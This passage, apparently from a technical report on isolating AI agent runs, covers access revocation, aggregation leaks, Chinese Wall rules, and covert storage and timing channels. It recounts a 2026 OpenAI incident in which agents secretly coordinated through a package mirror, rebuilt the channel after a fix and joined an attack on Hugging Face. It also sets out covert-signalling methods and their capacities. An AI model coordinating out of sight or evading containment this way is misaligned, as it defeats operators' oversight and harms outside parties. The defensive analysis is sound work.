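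Revocation can also fail to stop work that a run has already started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that after a credential is revoked, others derived from it may still work, jobs may be waiting in a queue, and services may have accepted requests they will carry out without checking again. An acknowledged cancellation doesn't prove that any of this has stopped.

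The protocol first blocks any new authority under the withdrawn grant, then has every service refuse further actions under it, and finally accounts for messages still in transit. The result is "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell", and a service that doesn't answer counts as "cannot tell". In tests, an action scheduled earlier still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only withdrew the grant in the central record. The action failed once the service carrying it out also refused it. These were small tests without real outside services, so they show that the logic works but not how the protocol would perform on a busy cluster.

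Zhu and Wang also consider a worker that serves two grants at once. If a job does work for both A and D and A loses its access, killing the job would destroy D's legitimate work, but leaving it alone might let it keep acting for A. They let the job continue only after the system reauthorises it under D's grant alone.

### Harmless pieces that reveal a secret

Grants that are each reasonable can together reveal a secret, which is known as the aggregation problem. Suppose A1 asks D for the average age of all 4,200 patients and receives 61.00500. A2 asks for the average age of the 4,199 patients without a certain rare disease and receives 61.00000. Neither average alone reveals any patient's age. But 4,200 × 61.005 − 4,199 × 61 = 82, so anyone in A who sees both answers can work out that the one patient with the disease is 82.

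Rounding both averages to one decimal place would prevent this subtraction, because the possible error would grow to hundreds of years. It wouldn't prevent others, such as asking for the number of patients over 80 with and without the disease. A broker therefore has to compare each request with everything A has already received, not just what A1 has.

If A1 and A2 send requests at the same moment, the broker could check both against the same history and approve both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* discusses an equivalent case in which two agents share a budget for one purchase and each buys the item. The broker can prevent this by checking and updating the shared record in one indivisible step, so that it always checks the second request against a history that includes the first.

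*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether language models can notice when separate answers add up to a secret. In each of its 119 scenarios, several defending agents each hold one table that is harmless on its own. In one, the first table links customer numbers to names, the second links those numbers to purchases, and the third lists insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three agents learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, which suggests he is checking himself for one.

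The attacker, Qwen3-32B, put its questions one at a time and received a correct plan in advance, so the tests show how much it can learn when it already knows what to ask. Half of the test measured whether the defenders stopped such attacks. The other half used questions whose combined answers were harmless, to see whether the defenders still allowed useful work. Patil and colleagues compared several defences:

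- **Plain reasoning.** The defender thinks step by step but knows only its own table.
- **Question history.** The defender also has a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions.
- **Modelling the questioner.** It uses the same information to estimate what the questioner already knows and could work out next.
- **Self-voting.** One defender makes the decision several times and refuses if any attempt says to refuse.
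- **Shared vote.** The defenders pool their records of questions and answers, and any one of them can block an answer.

The first number in each cell is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed to learn the secret. The second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
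| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Question history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Modelling the questioner | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Shared vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With plain reasoning, the two numbers for Qwen and for Gemini add up to exactly 100, meaning the questioner failed equally often in harmless and sensitive scenarios, as would happen if the defenders couldn't tell them apart. GPT-5 did much better, and a record of past questions helped it a lot but did little for the other two. Defenders evidently gain more from this record when they can reason about it well.

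Patil and colleagues favour the shared vote for its balance between secrecy and usefulness. On the average of those two scores, it came first with Gemini (79.8%), but self-voting did slightly better with Qwen, as did question history and modelling the questioner with GPT-5. With 119 scenarios, gaps of a point or two could easily be chance. The strictest measure is how often a defence both stopped the attack and allowed the matching harmless request. The best result on that measure was 61.8%, which is far too low to protect patient records.

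On a cluster, the shared vote also creates a new channel between compartments, because pooling the defenders' records lets D's agents learn what A asked G, and G's agents learn what D told A. The broker is a better place for the combined record, since it already sees every request and has no research task of its own. All of the stronger defences also started from a list of sensitive combinations, which an operator would have to write.

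### The Chinese Wall rule

Investment firms have long handled this kind of problem by barring analysts who have seen one company's plans from looking at a competitor's. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized this as an access rule. It groups each company's files into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. An analyst may start with any file. After that, the analyst may open a new file only if, for each file already read, the new one is in the same dataset or in a different conflict class.

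On the cluster, the operator can put A's and B's work in one conflict class. A fresh run may join either replication, but once it has read A's notes, it can't read B's. It can still read public papers, which are in no conflict class, and the rule doesn't forbid reading D's table, which is in a different class. The operator only has to predict which combinations would do harm, not what the run will need, so this suits exploratory work better than a fixed list of permissions.

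The history also helps in choosing a replacement, because a fixed list of current permissions doesn't show what a candidate has already read. In Brewer and Nash's example, an analyst falls ill and the firm needs to know whether the proposed replacement has read a competitor's files. Likewise, if B3 crashes, the history shows that A3 can't take over, so the operator has to start a fresh run.

Brewer and Nash attach the history to the person, because otherwise an analyst could open competing datasets through two different programs. On the cluster, the history should belong to the whole compartment, since A2 can read anything that A1 writes down. An analyst can't forget an oil company's plans, but a new agent run starts with an empty history if it inherits no notes, saved memory or files from an old one.

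A rule about reading doesn't stop A1 from writing its findings into a file that belongs to neither replication, where B1 can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let somebody write to a dataset only if they can't read confidential information from any other. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this lets people write almost nothing. For example, if A1 has read both A's notes and D's table, it can't write to A or to D. Kessler instead proposed building more walls as information moves.

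The labels from Denning's model offer a simpler solution. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) expresses the policy as labels in a lattice. For this cluster, the operator could forbid any label that contains both A and B, which rules out 4 of the 16 possible labels. The system refuses any read that would give a run a forbidden label, but A1 can still write to a joint folder labelled {A, D}. The rule also blocks indirect routes such as a common leaderboard, whose label would include A.

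This is a problem for G, which has to score both replications. Brewer and Nash proved that covering every dataset takes at least as many people as there are datasets in the largest conflict class, which has two here. G1 could score A and G2 could score B, in separate environments with separate files. G3 would read neither until both had submitted. The conflict would then be over, and the operator could lift the wall so that G3 can compare the results.

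Brewer and Nash let everyone read "sanitized" information, meaning information disguised to hide which company it came from. They assume that people can disguise it well enough and don't address what a reader could infer from it, so their rule doesn't solve the aggregation problem by itself. The two averages that revealed a patient's age would both have counted as sanitized.

The operator can, however, extend the rule to combinations that someone has identified as dangerous. Suppose the names, purchases and insurance claims in John's case reveal a secret only when somebody has all three. If the operator puts the three tables in one conflict class, each compartment may read only one of them. If the operator instead forbids only the label that contains all three, a compartment may read any two. This allows seven of the eight possible combinations, compared with four under the conflict class.

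## Shared services that let separated agents exchange information

A broker can keep B's notes away from A1 while A and B still install software from the same package mirror. A run can change what the mirror stores, and other runs can look up its contents. This is enough to make the mirror a storage channel, even though nobody sets one up to carry messages.

Most mirrors fill themselves on demand. The first time a run asks for a package, the mirror downloads it from the public internet, saves a copy and serves that copy to everyone who asks later. Suppose A1 wants a library for survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until an event such as a relapse:

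1. A1 asks the mirror for the library, which the mirror doesn't have yet.
2. The mirror fetches the library and saves it with its name and the time.
3. B1 lists the mirror's contents and finds a survival-analysis library that arrived an hour ago.

B1 now knows something about A's method, although A1 only installed software and B1 only looked at a list. Installing a package is a way of writing as well as reading, because each request can leave an entry behind. If the two runs were cooperating, they could send much more. Python's public index lists over 500,000 packages, so the choice of one carries about 19 bits.

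The channel can carry much more information when a run can choose text that the service saves, such as a file name, a tag or a comment. If the service allows 64 different characters, each one carries up to 6 bits, so a 100-character name carries up to 600 bits. Two such names could hold G's 1,000-bit answer key.

In 1983 Richard Kemmerer proposed the shared resource matrix, a way to find these channels before anyone uses them. The operator makes a table with a row for every attribute of a service (names, sizes, dates, counters, error messages) and a column for every operation a run can perform. Each cell records whether the operation changes or reveals the attribute. If A can change an attribute and B can perform an operation that reveals it, that attribute is a possible channel. For example, A can change the list of stored packages by installing one, and B can then view the list.

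Filling in the matrix is tedious for a product with hundreds of operations, and an upgrade can add more. The two-run test can expose a channel that the operator forgot to list.

### Five services and what they store

| Service | What one run can change | What another run may see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Uploaded files, and the names of packages it requests | File lists, saved names, download counts | A fixed read-only snapshot, or a mirror for each compartment |
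| Web cache | Which pages it stores, and the addresses in its records | Stored pages, fetch times, request records | A cache for each compartment, with private records and no requests that change outside sites |
| Dataset store | Files, descriptions, tags, versions | The catalogue, converted copies, access times | Read-only data and catalogue, private working copies |
| Logs | Messages, error reports, run names | Search results and dashboards | Each run reads back only its own entries |
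| Job queue | Job names, comments, arguments, number of jobs | Queue lists, job numbers, busy machines | A separate account for each compartment, which sees only its own jobs |

A web cache stores copies of public pages so that runs can read them without direct internet access. Web addresses can contain free text, so runs can leave messages for each other in any shared record of requested addresses. OpenAI gives an invented example, based on behaviour it had seen, in which an agent writes its answer to one test question and a request for the answer to another into an address, which a shared index page then stores.

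Web caches can also connect runs through outside websites. In May 2026, agents at OpenAI used the company's web cache to write files to an external site. A cache meant for reading should refuse requests that upload or change anything, although an ordinary visit may still increase a public page counter. A frozen set of pages would be even better for A and B, because both replications would read the same version of every page.

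An operator who mounts the 2 TB dataset read-only in every container can easily overlook the catalogue, a separate web service that holds the dataset's description, tags and list of versions. If A1 can edit the description, it can leave a note there without changing the data.

Logs often collect information that nobody meant to share. If D1's script fails on a badly formatted row, the error report may contain the whole row, including the patient's diagnosis. D1 needs the report to fix its script, so the log service should return it to D1 and hide it from the other compartments. Others must still be able to read the results log, which the label check described earlier protects.

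### What a job queue shows

Job schedulers developed on scientific clusters whose users were colleagues and mostly didn't mind seeing one another's work. Slurm, which many of these clusters use, by default lets every user list all jobs with their names, owners and current states. A more detailed query can show a job's command, arguments and working directory.

Suppose B1 looks at the queue and sees that A2 is running `fit.py --outcome=relapse --exclude-site=4`. B1 now knows what A measures and that A left out site 4's data. B1 may then check site 4 for problems it would otherwise have missed, or exclude the site too. The owner's name and the number of jobs can also reveal information. If A2 submits 200 short jobs overnight, B1 can guess that A is trying many settings.

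Clusters with more sensitive work use several settings to separate their users:

- Slurm's `PrivateData` setting can hide other users' jobs and usage records.
- The Linux option `hidepid` hides other users' processes and their arguments.
- The scheduler can give each job its own temporary directory, and can reserve a whole machine for one user at a time.
- Users can log in only to machines where they have a job running.

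However, these settings separate user accounts, and an agent platform may submit every job from a single account. Slurm would then treat all twelve agents as one user, and `PrivateData` would hide nothing from them. The operator needs at least one account for each compartment. A1, A2 and A3 can then see one another's jobs, which helps them divide up work, but they cannot see B's. G would need two accounts while G1 scores A and G2 scores B.

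Even when the job list is hidden, an agent can use Slurm's job numbers to count the jobs others submit. Slurm numbers jobs in the order they arrive, so if B1 submits two jobs and gets the numbers 5,001 and 5,009, it knows that others submitted seven in between. If A1 can submit anywhere from 0 to 63 short jobs in that interval, the count can carry up to 6 bits, although other users' jobs will obscure some of it. The operator can prevent this by putting the scheduler behind a gateway that numbers each compartment's jobs separately. B1 could still learn something from how long its own jobs wait.

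Under these settings, an agent can't see the queue, so it doesn't know why its job hasn't started. It may submit the job again, which makes the queue longer. The operator could publish the cluster's load once an hour on a four-level scale, from quiet to full. This would carry at most 2 bits an hour, or 48 bits a day, so sending G's answer key this way would take about three weeks.

### The package mirror at OpenAI

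In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, the company had separated its runs but not the services they used. Each run of a training or testing task had its own container, and OpenAI controlled each container's network access separately. Some runs had no internet or tools, while others could browse or install packages within limits. Those that installed packages used an internal mirror, the commercial product Artifactory, and many runs shared the same credential for it.

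OpenAI designed these controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and connections to forbidden sites, and to record what its models did on the network. It doesn't name messages between runs as a risk, but any run with the shared credential could leave something in the mirror for another such run to find, and the credential didn't show which run had left it.

The earliest confirmed file that an agent wrote to the mirror dates from April 20. The first message came on May 12, when an agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the mirror that named the file and added "upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The credential that OpenAI had given the agents for installing packages also let them write files, so they didn't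 have to break into anything.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the exchange. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May. On June 27, staff investigating a security alert found that agents in a cybersecurity test were passing messages through the mirror, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or how much the messages mattered. On July 4, the agents used the mirror so heavily that it stopped working.

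OpenAI rebuilt the mirror on July 5 and 6. It removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests those runs could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. On July 8, agents started a second board on the rebuilt mirror. This time they wrote their messages in the names of directories in the mirror's cache instead of in files.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that agents could create these directories with only the permissions needed to install packages, and that the mirror software doesn't isolate different users' activity. Removing the credential had therefore closed one way to write to the mirror, but the runs still shared it. The agents may also have known what to look for, since OpenAI says the model behind the second board was in training while the first board was in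 use.

Over 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most were short messages, but about 6,000 were files, each spread over hundreds or thousands of cache entries. Limiting the length of names would have achieved little without also limiting their number. The board took up 1.2 million of the roughly 20 million entries in the cache. On first inspection, fewer than 5% of the remaining entries looked like ordinary package use. Counting new entries would probably have revealed the problem early.

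Agents used the board to ask for help, hand out tasks, and share findings, tools and credentials for outside services. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. This is the main reason to take an unplanned channel seriously before anything harmful has passed through it.

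On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in parts of the cache readable without a credential.

In autumn 2026, an analysis of tests by the research company Trajectory Labs found that agents had again made a message board in a shared package cache, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

The agent that wrote the May 12 note needed a file for its task but had no way to get it. Blocked tasks also prompted most of the discussion in July, when the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of them (22%), even after many attempts. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so each unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

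Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard, and others are impossible because the weakness the agent is told to use can't produce the required result. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs have this fault. That exceeds the 22% of tasks that remain unsolved, but both figures can be right if models sometimes reached a correct answer by an unintended route.

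The 93% doesn't prove that agents with solvable tasks would have left the mirror alone. Difficult tasks keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the board. Training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official messaging tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to runs without the tool.

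OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that some agents had written notes into shared services as a memory aid or to test how the service worked. Other agents came across the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and started using the service to collaborate. In one of the training runs for the model that led the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as giving data to other agents, rose sharply.

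An operator can reduce the demand for such channels with fairly little effort. Before launch, a script can check that every file a task mentions exists and that the run can reach it. The agent should also have an approved way to report that it is stuck, perhaps a "missing file" option on the mediator's form, and be able to use it without being penalized. The agent of May 12 might then have asked a person who could supply the file or cancel the task. At OpenAI's scale, some broken tasks will still get through, as the company acknowledges, so these measures can't replace closing the channel.

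### OpenAI's remedies

On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories on the mirror that agents had used for messages. It then blocked its research containers from reaching the mirror, and later removed the mirror from that environment. It also greatly reduced the containers' access to the web cache. All runs there had to move into small virtual machines. These protect the host but would not have prevented the message board, because every virtual machine could still have reached the same mirror.

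The longer-term plan limits outbound connections to a short list of approved destinations, with separate controls around each sandbox and around the whole cluster. High-risk runs may get web content only from a cached service, and only if their work requires it. Any supporting service that these runs can still reach must be isolated, restricted or replaced. This last measure most directly addresses the design error, since OpenAI had previously treated the mirror as part of the protection.

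OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, already knowing the details of the incident. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 staff identified the board but let the test continue. OpenAI's new rules may do more to fix this. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company is also drawing up a list of events that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between runs.

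### What METR and Redwood could check

Most public information about the incident comes from OpenAI, which makes the outside investigation valuable. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It also gave them the board's 1.2 million entries and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

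They could check the size of the board fairly well by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to find where in the transcripts an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so the data covered a little over 90% of what those agents did there.

The agents also exchanged messages outside the main board, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the mirror. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with what they saw but didn't examine it closely. The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 items are therefore well supported for the main board, and the totals for all channels must be somewhat higher.

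They couldn't check how the exchange began or whether the remedies work. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and almost all their data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were outside the scope, and they didn't see its report before it came out. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the May 12 note, the removal of the credential or the 93% figure, which all rest on OpenAI's account. There is no obvious reason to doubt these claims, and several are embarrassing to the company.

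The three investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't question the model that did most of the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. The amount of material was a larger difficulty. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and they sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

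### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mirror for each compartment | Messages between compartments through the mirror | Messages within a compartment, and any common server behind the mirrors | Several servers to maintain |
| Prebuilt images | All exchange through package installation | Every other shared service | Waiting for a new image when a package is missing |
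| Read-only snapshots | Uploads and newly saved names | Visible access records, and the choice of what goes into the next snapshot | Older packages |
| Separate credentials | Anonymous use, and access by finished runs | Anything that the service shows to all its users | Issuing and cancelling credentials |
| Hidden metadata | Accidental discovery of names, owners and counts | Names that another run can guess | Harder fault-finding |

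Separate mirrors are practical for four compartments. If each compartment uses 50 GB of packages, four mirrors take 200 GB, a tenth of the space of the shared dataset. Maintenance is a bigger burden, since someone has to configure and update four servers. The operator also has to check where the mirrors get their packages. If all four fetch from one central server that fills on demand and lets them list its contents, the compartments can still exchange information through that server.

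Separate package mirrors don't suit a system like OpenAI's, where every run was supposed to be isolated from every other, because it would need tens of thousands of mirrors, one for each run. Prebuilt images suit it better, since the packages are already in the container and the run never has to contact a mirror.

It is hard to predict which packages a run will need in its image, just as it is hard to predict which permissions it will need. If each of the twelve runs has a 5% chance of needing a package that its image lacks, the chance that at least one run has to stop and wait is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A short delay is acceptable when an experiment takes days, but it is more of a problem for an agent that tries a different library every few minutes.

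A read-only snapshot offers more choice. The operator copies a large set of packages on a fixed date and serves them as plain files. At an average of 10 MB each, the 5,000 most popular packages would take 50 GB. A simple file server has far fewer functions than a full package manager, so there are fewer operations to enter in Kemmerer's matrix. Agents miss the newest releases, but A and B can both use the same versions, so any difference in their results can't come from the software.

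The snapshot must not depend on what the runs request. If the operator added requested packages every night and gave the new snapshot to every compartment, each request could carry about 19 bits from one compartment to another, and 53 requests could carry G's whole answer key. The operator can avoid this by choosing packages based on public download statistics and delivering any extra package only to the compartment that requested it.

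Separate credentials are worth having on any cluster because they help label entries and let the operator cut off one run without stopping the others. But a credential controls what a run may do to a service. If every permitted run can read and add to a common list, separate credentials do little to stop runs from exchanging information, so the service also has to keep each run's entries apart. At OpenAI, parts of the cache were readable without any credential.

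Hiding metadata prevents accidental leaks better than it prevents deliberate communication. It would keep B1 from coming across A's survival-analysis library or A2's job arguments, which may be enough for two replications whose agents aren't trying to communicate. Agents that are trying can still guess likely names, and copies of one model may guess the same ones. If a service replies differently to a name that exists and one that doesn't, hiding the list won't stop them.

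For the twelve agents, a sensible arrangement is an image with the common packages, one fixed snapshot for the rest, and separate deliveries of anything unusual. Each run gets its own credential, and each compartment gets its own web cache and scheduler account. The operator can check this arrangement with the two-run test, using A1's choice between two unusual packages as the secret. The operator needs to repeat the test after each software update, because a new version may save or display something the old one didn't.

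## Schedulers, processors and prompt caches that leak through timing

Even with separate package mirrors and a hidden job list, the compartments compete for processors, disks and the model server. When two compartments share a resource, demand from one changes how long the other waits. This effect, called contention, can carry information without leaving a file or a name, so deleting files and hiding lists doesn't stop it.

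Suppose A and B send jobs averaging ten minutes to the same machine. In the simplest model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average job length, where ρ is the share of time the machine is busy. If B alone keeps the machine busy 30% of the time, its average wait is about 4 minutes. If A then adds enough work to fill another 50%, B's average wait rises to 40 minutes. B1 can tell from the delay that somebody has started a lot of work, even though it can't see A's jobs.

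A didn't intend to tell B1 anything, and an accidental leak like this needs only an observer. Deliberate signalling needs a sender that varies its demand in an agreed pattern and a receiver that measures its own delays. The same distinction applies to all the resources below.

| Shared resource | What it can reveal by accident | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | When a neighbour submits a lot of work | Jobs of its own in the queue |
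| Processor cache | Which parts of memory a neighbour's program uses | Code on the same processor and an accurate clock |
| Storage | When a neighbour loads data or saves a model | Files on the same disks |
| Graphics processor | When a neighbour trains, and roughly how long each step takes | Work on the same card |
| Prompt cache | Whether somebody recently sent a prompt with a certain opening | A good guess at the opening |

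The scheduler reveals little beyond how busy others are, but that can affect a replication. If B1 notices that the queue cleared on Tuesday, it may guess that A has finished and stop looking for problems sooner. Storage leaks similar information, since B1's reads slow down whenever A1 starts a pass through the 2 TB dataset. Training on a graphics processor repeats the same steps thousands of times, so another job on the same card may be able to recognise the pattern and estimate the model's size.

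A processor cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data. Two virtual machines can share one, and each pushes out some of the other's data, so how quickly a program can read its data depends partly on what the other machine has been doing. As Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, researchers have used cache timing to recover encryption keys from programs that weren't cooperating. An agent would probably have to measure timing deliberately to learn anything this specific.

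### What prompt caching reveals

A language model computes intermediate values for each token in a prompt and uses them when it processes later tokens. A prompt cache saves these values. When another prompt opens with the same text, the server can reuse them instead of computing them again, so the answer starts sooner. The match has to be exact from the first token. "Compare relapse rates by age" and "Compare relapse rates by sex" share an opening, but "Please compare relapse rates by age" matches neither because it starts with a different word.

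If B1 suspects that A is working from a particular paper, it can send a prompt that opens with the paper's text and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody sent the same opening recently. This works without A's cooperation.

Gu and colleagues measured this leak at 17 companies that sell access to language models, in September and October 2024. Their test is a version of the two-run test:

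1. One account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, between 1 and 25 times, so that the service has a chance to cache it.
2. Another account sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and records how long the first token of the reply takes.
3. For comparison, the researchers also time a new random prompt of the same length, which cannot be in the cache.
4. After 250 timings of each kind, in random order, they compare the two distributions.

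If a service doesn't cache prompts, the two distributions are the same. Gu and colleagues used a significance level of 10⁻⁸, so a false alarm was unlikely. They first tested with one account in both roles, then with two accounts in the same organisation where they could, and finally with two unrelated customers.

Caching was detectable at eight of the 17 companies. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, one customer's prompt could speed up the reply to a different customer. OpenAI shared its cache this widely only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. For GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation stated.

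The researchers scored how well a single timing could identify a cache hit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most services scored around 0.8. The fastest replies were almost always hits, but many hits took as long as ordinary requests. Scores were much lower for short prompts and fell to chance for very short ones. Timing at the server, which removes internet delays, raised the score for GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.86 and made almost no difference elsewhere. B1 would therefore gain little accuracy from being on the same cluster as the model server. Having few neighbours would help it more, because a hit on the cluster must come from one of twelve agents rather than from any customer of a public service.

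Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct a prompt they didn't already know. An observer would have to guess it one token at a time, a single wrong guess ends the match, and the researchers couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token. Each measurement also puts the observer's prompt into the cache, so a second measurement may detect only that prompt. Gu and colleagues suggest that prompts built from a known template, with private details filled in, may be easier to attack. D's prompts could well fit this pattern if they repeat the same instructions for every patient. Putting the instructions first and the patient's details last would help, because correctly guessing the details would then add only a few matching tokens.

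Gu and colleagues told the affected companies in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. Anthropic seems to have narrowed its sharing further. Its earlier documentation, *Prompt Caching (beta)*, described caches as separate for each organisation. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a course handout, lists them as separate for each workspace (a subdivision of an organisation's account) on Anthropic's own service, but as shared across the organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. An operator who rents a model through one organisation's account should check this, since A and B could still share a cache that no other customer can use.

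A cache hit can also be detected without timing. Gu and colleagues found no difference in speed on DeepSeek, but its replies included the number of tokens that had come from the cache. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, so a user could not learn anything about others from this number. If A and B shared a cache, B1 could use the number to see exactly how much of its prompt was cached, and adding delays would not prevent this.

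### How much a timing channel can carry

Suppose two runs do cooperate. The sender transmits r symbols per second, each either a delay or no delay, and the receiver misreads a fraction p of them. If the errors are independent and equally common in both directions, the channel capacity in bits per second is

C = r(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the binary entropy, which measures how much uncertainty the errors create. It is 0 when the receiver makes no errors and 1 when half the symbols are wrong, which is no better than guessing. At r = 10 and p = 0.1, H is 0.469 and the capacity is about 5.3 bits per second. Leaking a 128-bit encryption key then takes about 24 seconds. The table shows how the times change with the error rate at r = 10.

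| Error rate p | Capacity, bits per second | A 128-bit key | G's 1,000-bit answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 14 s | 1.8 min |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 24 s | 3.1 min |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.8 min | 14 min |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 7.3 min | 57 min |
| 0.45 | 0.07 | 30 min | 3.8 h |

These times are minimums, because the formula assumes an ideal error-correcting code. Even so, a channel with a 45% symbol error rate can carry the whole answer key in an afternoon. Under the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, a channel of less than one bit per second was acceptable in most settings, but that limit is too loose to protect G's answers.

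A slow channel can carry a key or an answer because those are small, but a one-gigabyte dataset would take about 48 years at 5.3 bits per second. However, if D's records are stored encrypted on a shared disk and A1 can copy the file, A1 needs only the 128-bit key to read them all. The operator should therefore keep both the encrypted file and the key away from A.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October 2026 that separated test agents had signaled to one another through shared resources. But most of the tests gave the agents the channel or the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*.

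Some timing channels are fast enough to carry a dataset. Tom's Hardware cites a 2017 demonstration of a channel between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud that could carry a remote-login session. A channel running at 100,000 bits per second, for example, would transfer a gigabyte in about 22 hours. An operator therefore has to measure a channel's speed before relying on it being slow.

If the two-run test finds a difference of δ, then p is at least ½ − δ/2. Suppose B's script repeatedly times one operation while A is either idle or busy, and δ is 0.1 for a single timing. Then p is at least 0.45, and at ten timings per second the two runs could exchange about 0.07 bits per second. This estimate treats each timing as either fast or slow, so a receiver that uses the exact times may do somewhat better.

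### Kemmerer's matrix for timing

Measurement only covers the operations that somebody thought to time. Kemmerer designed his shared resource matrix to find timing channels as well as storage channels, and he listed four conditions for a timing channel:

- Sender and receiver can both use the same attribute of a resource.
- Both have some reference for time, such as a clock.
- The sender can change how long the receiver's operation takes.
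- Something starts the two programs and keeps their actions in the right order.

The only change to the matrix is that an operation counts as revealing an attribute if its duration depends on that attribute. A small part of the matrix for this cluster might look like this:

| Attribute | Run submits a job | Scheduler starts a job | Run reads a file | Run sends a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free machines | Reveals | Reveals, changes | | |
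| Disk load | | Reveals | Reveals, changes | |
| Prompt cache contents | | | | Reveals, changes |

The last row shows the channel Gu and colleagues measured. Sending a prompt both changes the cache and reveals what was in it, so A and B can affect each other with that one operation.

Submitting a job can reveal disk load if the scheduler holds back new jobs when the disks are busy, even though the cell for that operation and disk load is empty. When A1 reads heavily, B1's job waits longer in the queue. B1 can then learn about A1's reading from the delay, without reading a file itself.

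Kemmerer's method finds such indirect paths with a mechanical rule. If an operation reveals attribute X and changes attribute Y, then any operation that reveals Y may also reveal X. Here, starting a job reveals disk load to the scheduler and changes the number of free machines, so the operator adds "reveals" to the empty cell. The operator applies the rule until it adds nothing new. The method produces some false alarms because the matrix records that a path exists, but not how much information it can carry. The two-run test can then measure the suspicious paths.

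### Dedicated hosts and idle machines

The most thorough defence against contention is to share less hardware. If each compartment has its own physical machines, A can't affect B through a processor cache, a graphics card or a local disk. The model server, the network storage and the scheduler must also be separate, or the compartments will still contend for them.

Fixed processor shares leave capacity idle. Suppose a cluster has 64 graphics processors, divided equally among four compartments. While G waits for submissions, its 16 processors do nothing, which wastes 25% of the cluster, or 384 processor-hours a day. If the other three compartments could borrow them, each would have a third more capacity, and work that takes four days could take three. Such waste would be common. If each compartment is busy 75% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is idle 68% of the time (1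 − 0.75⁴).

Borrowing reopens the channel, because A can tell from its extra processors that G is idle. The operator can limit the leak by deciding only once a day whether to lend out all of G's quarter of the processors or none of it. Each decision then carries at most one bit, so leaking G's answer key would take almost three years. However, G's processors would still be idle whenever it ran out of work in the middle of a day.

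### Fixed time slots and lattice scheduling

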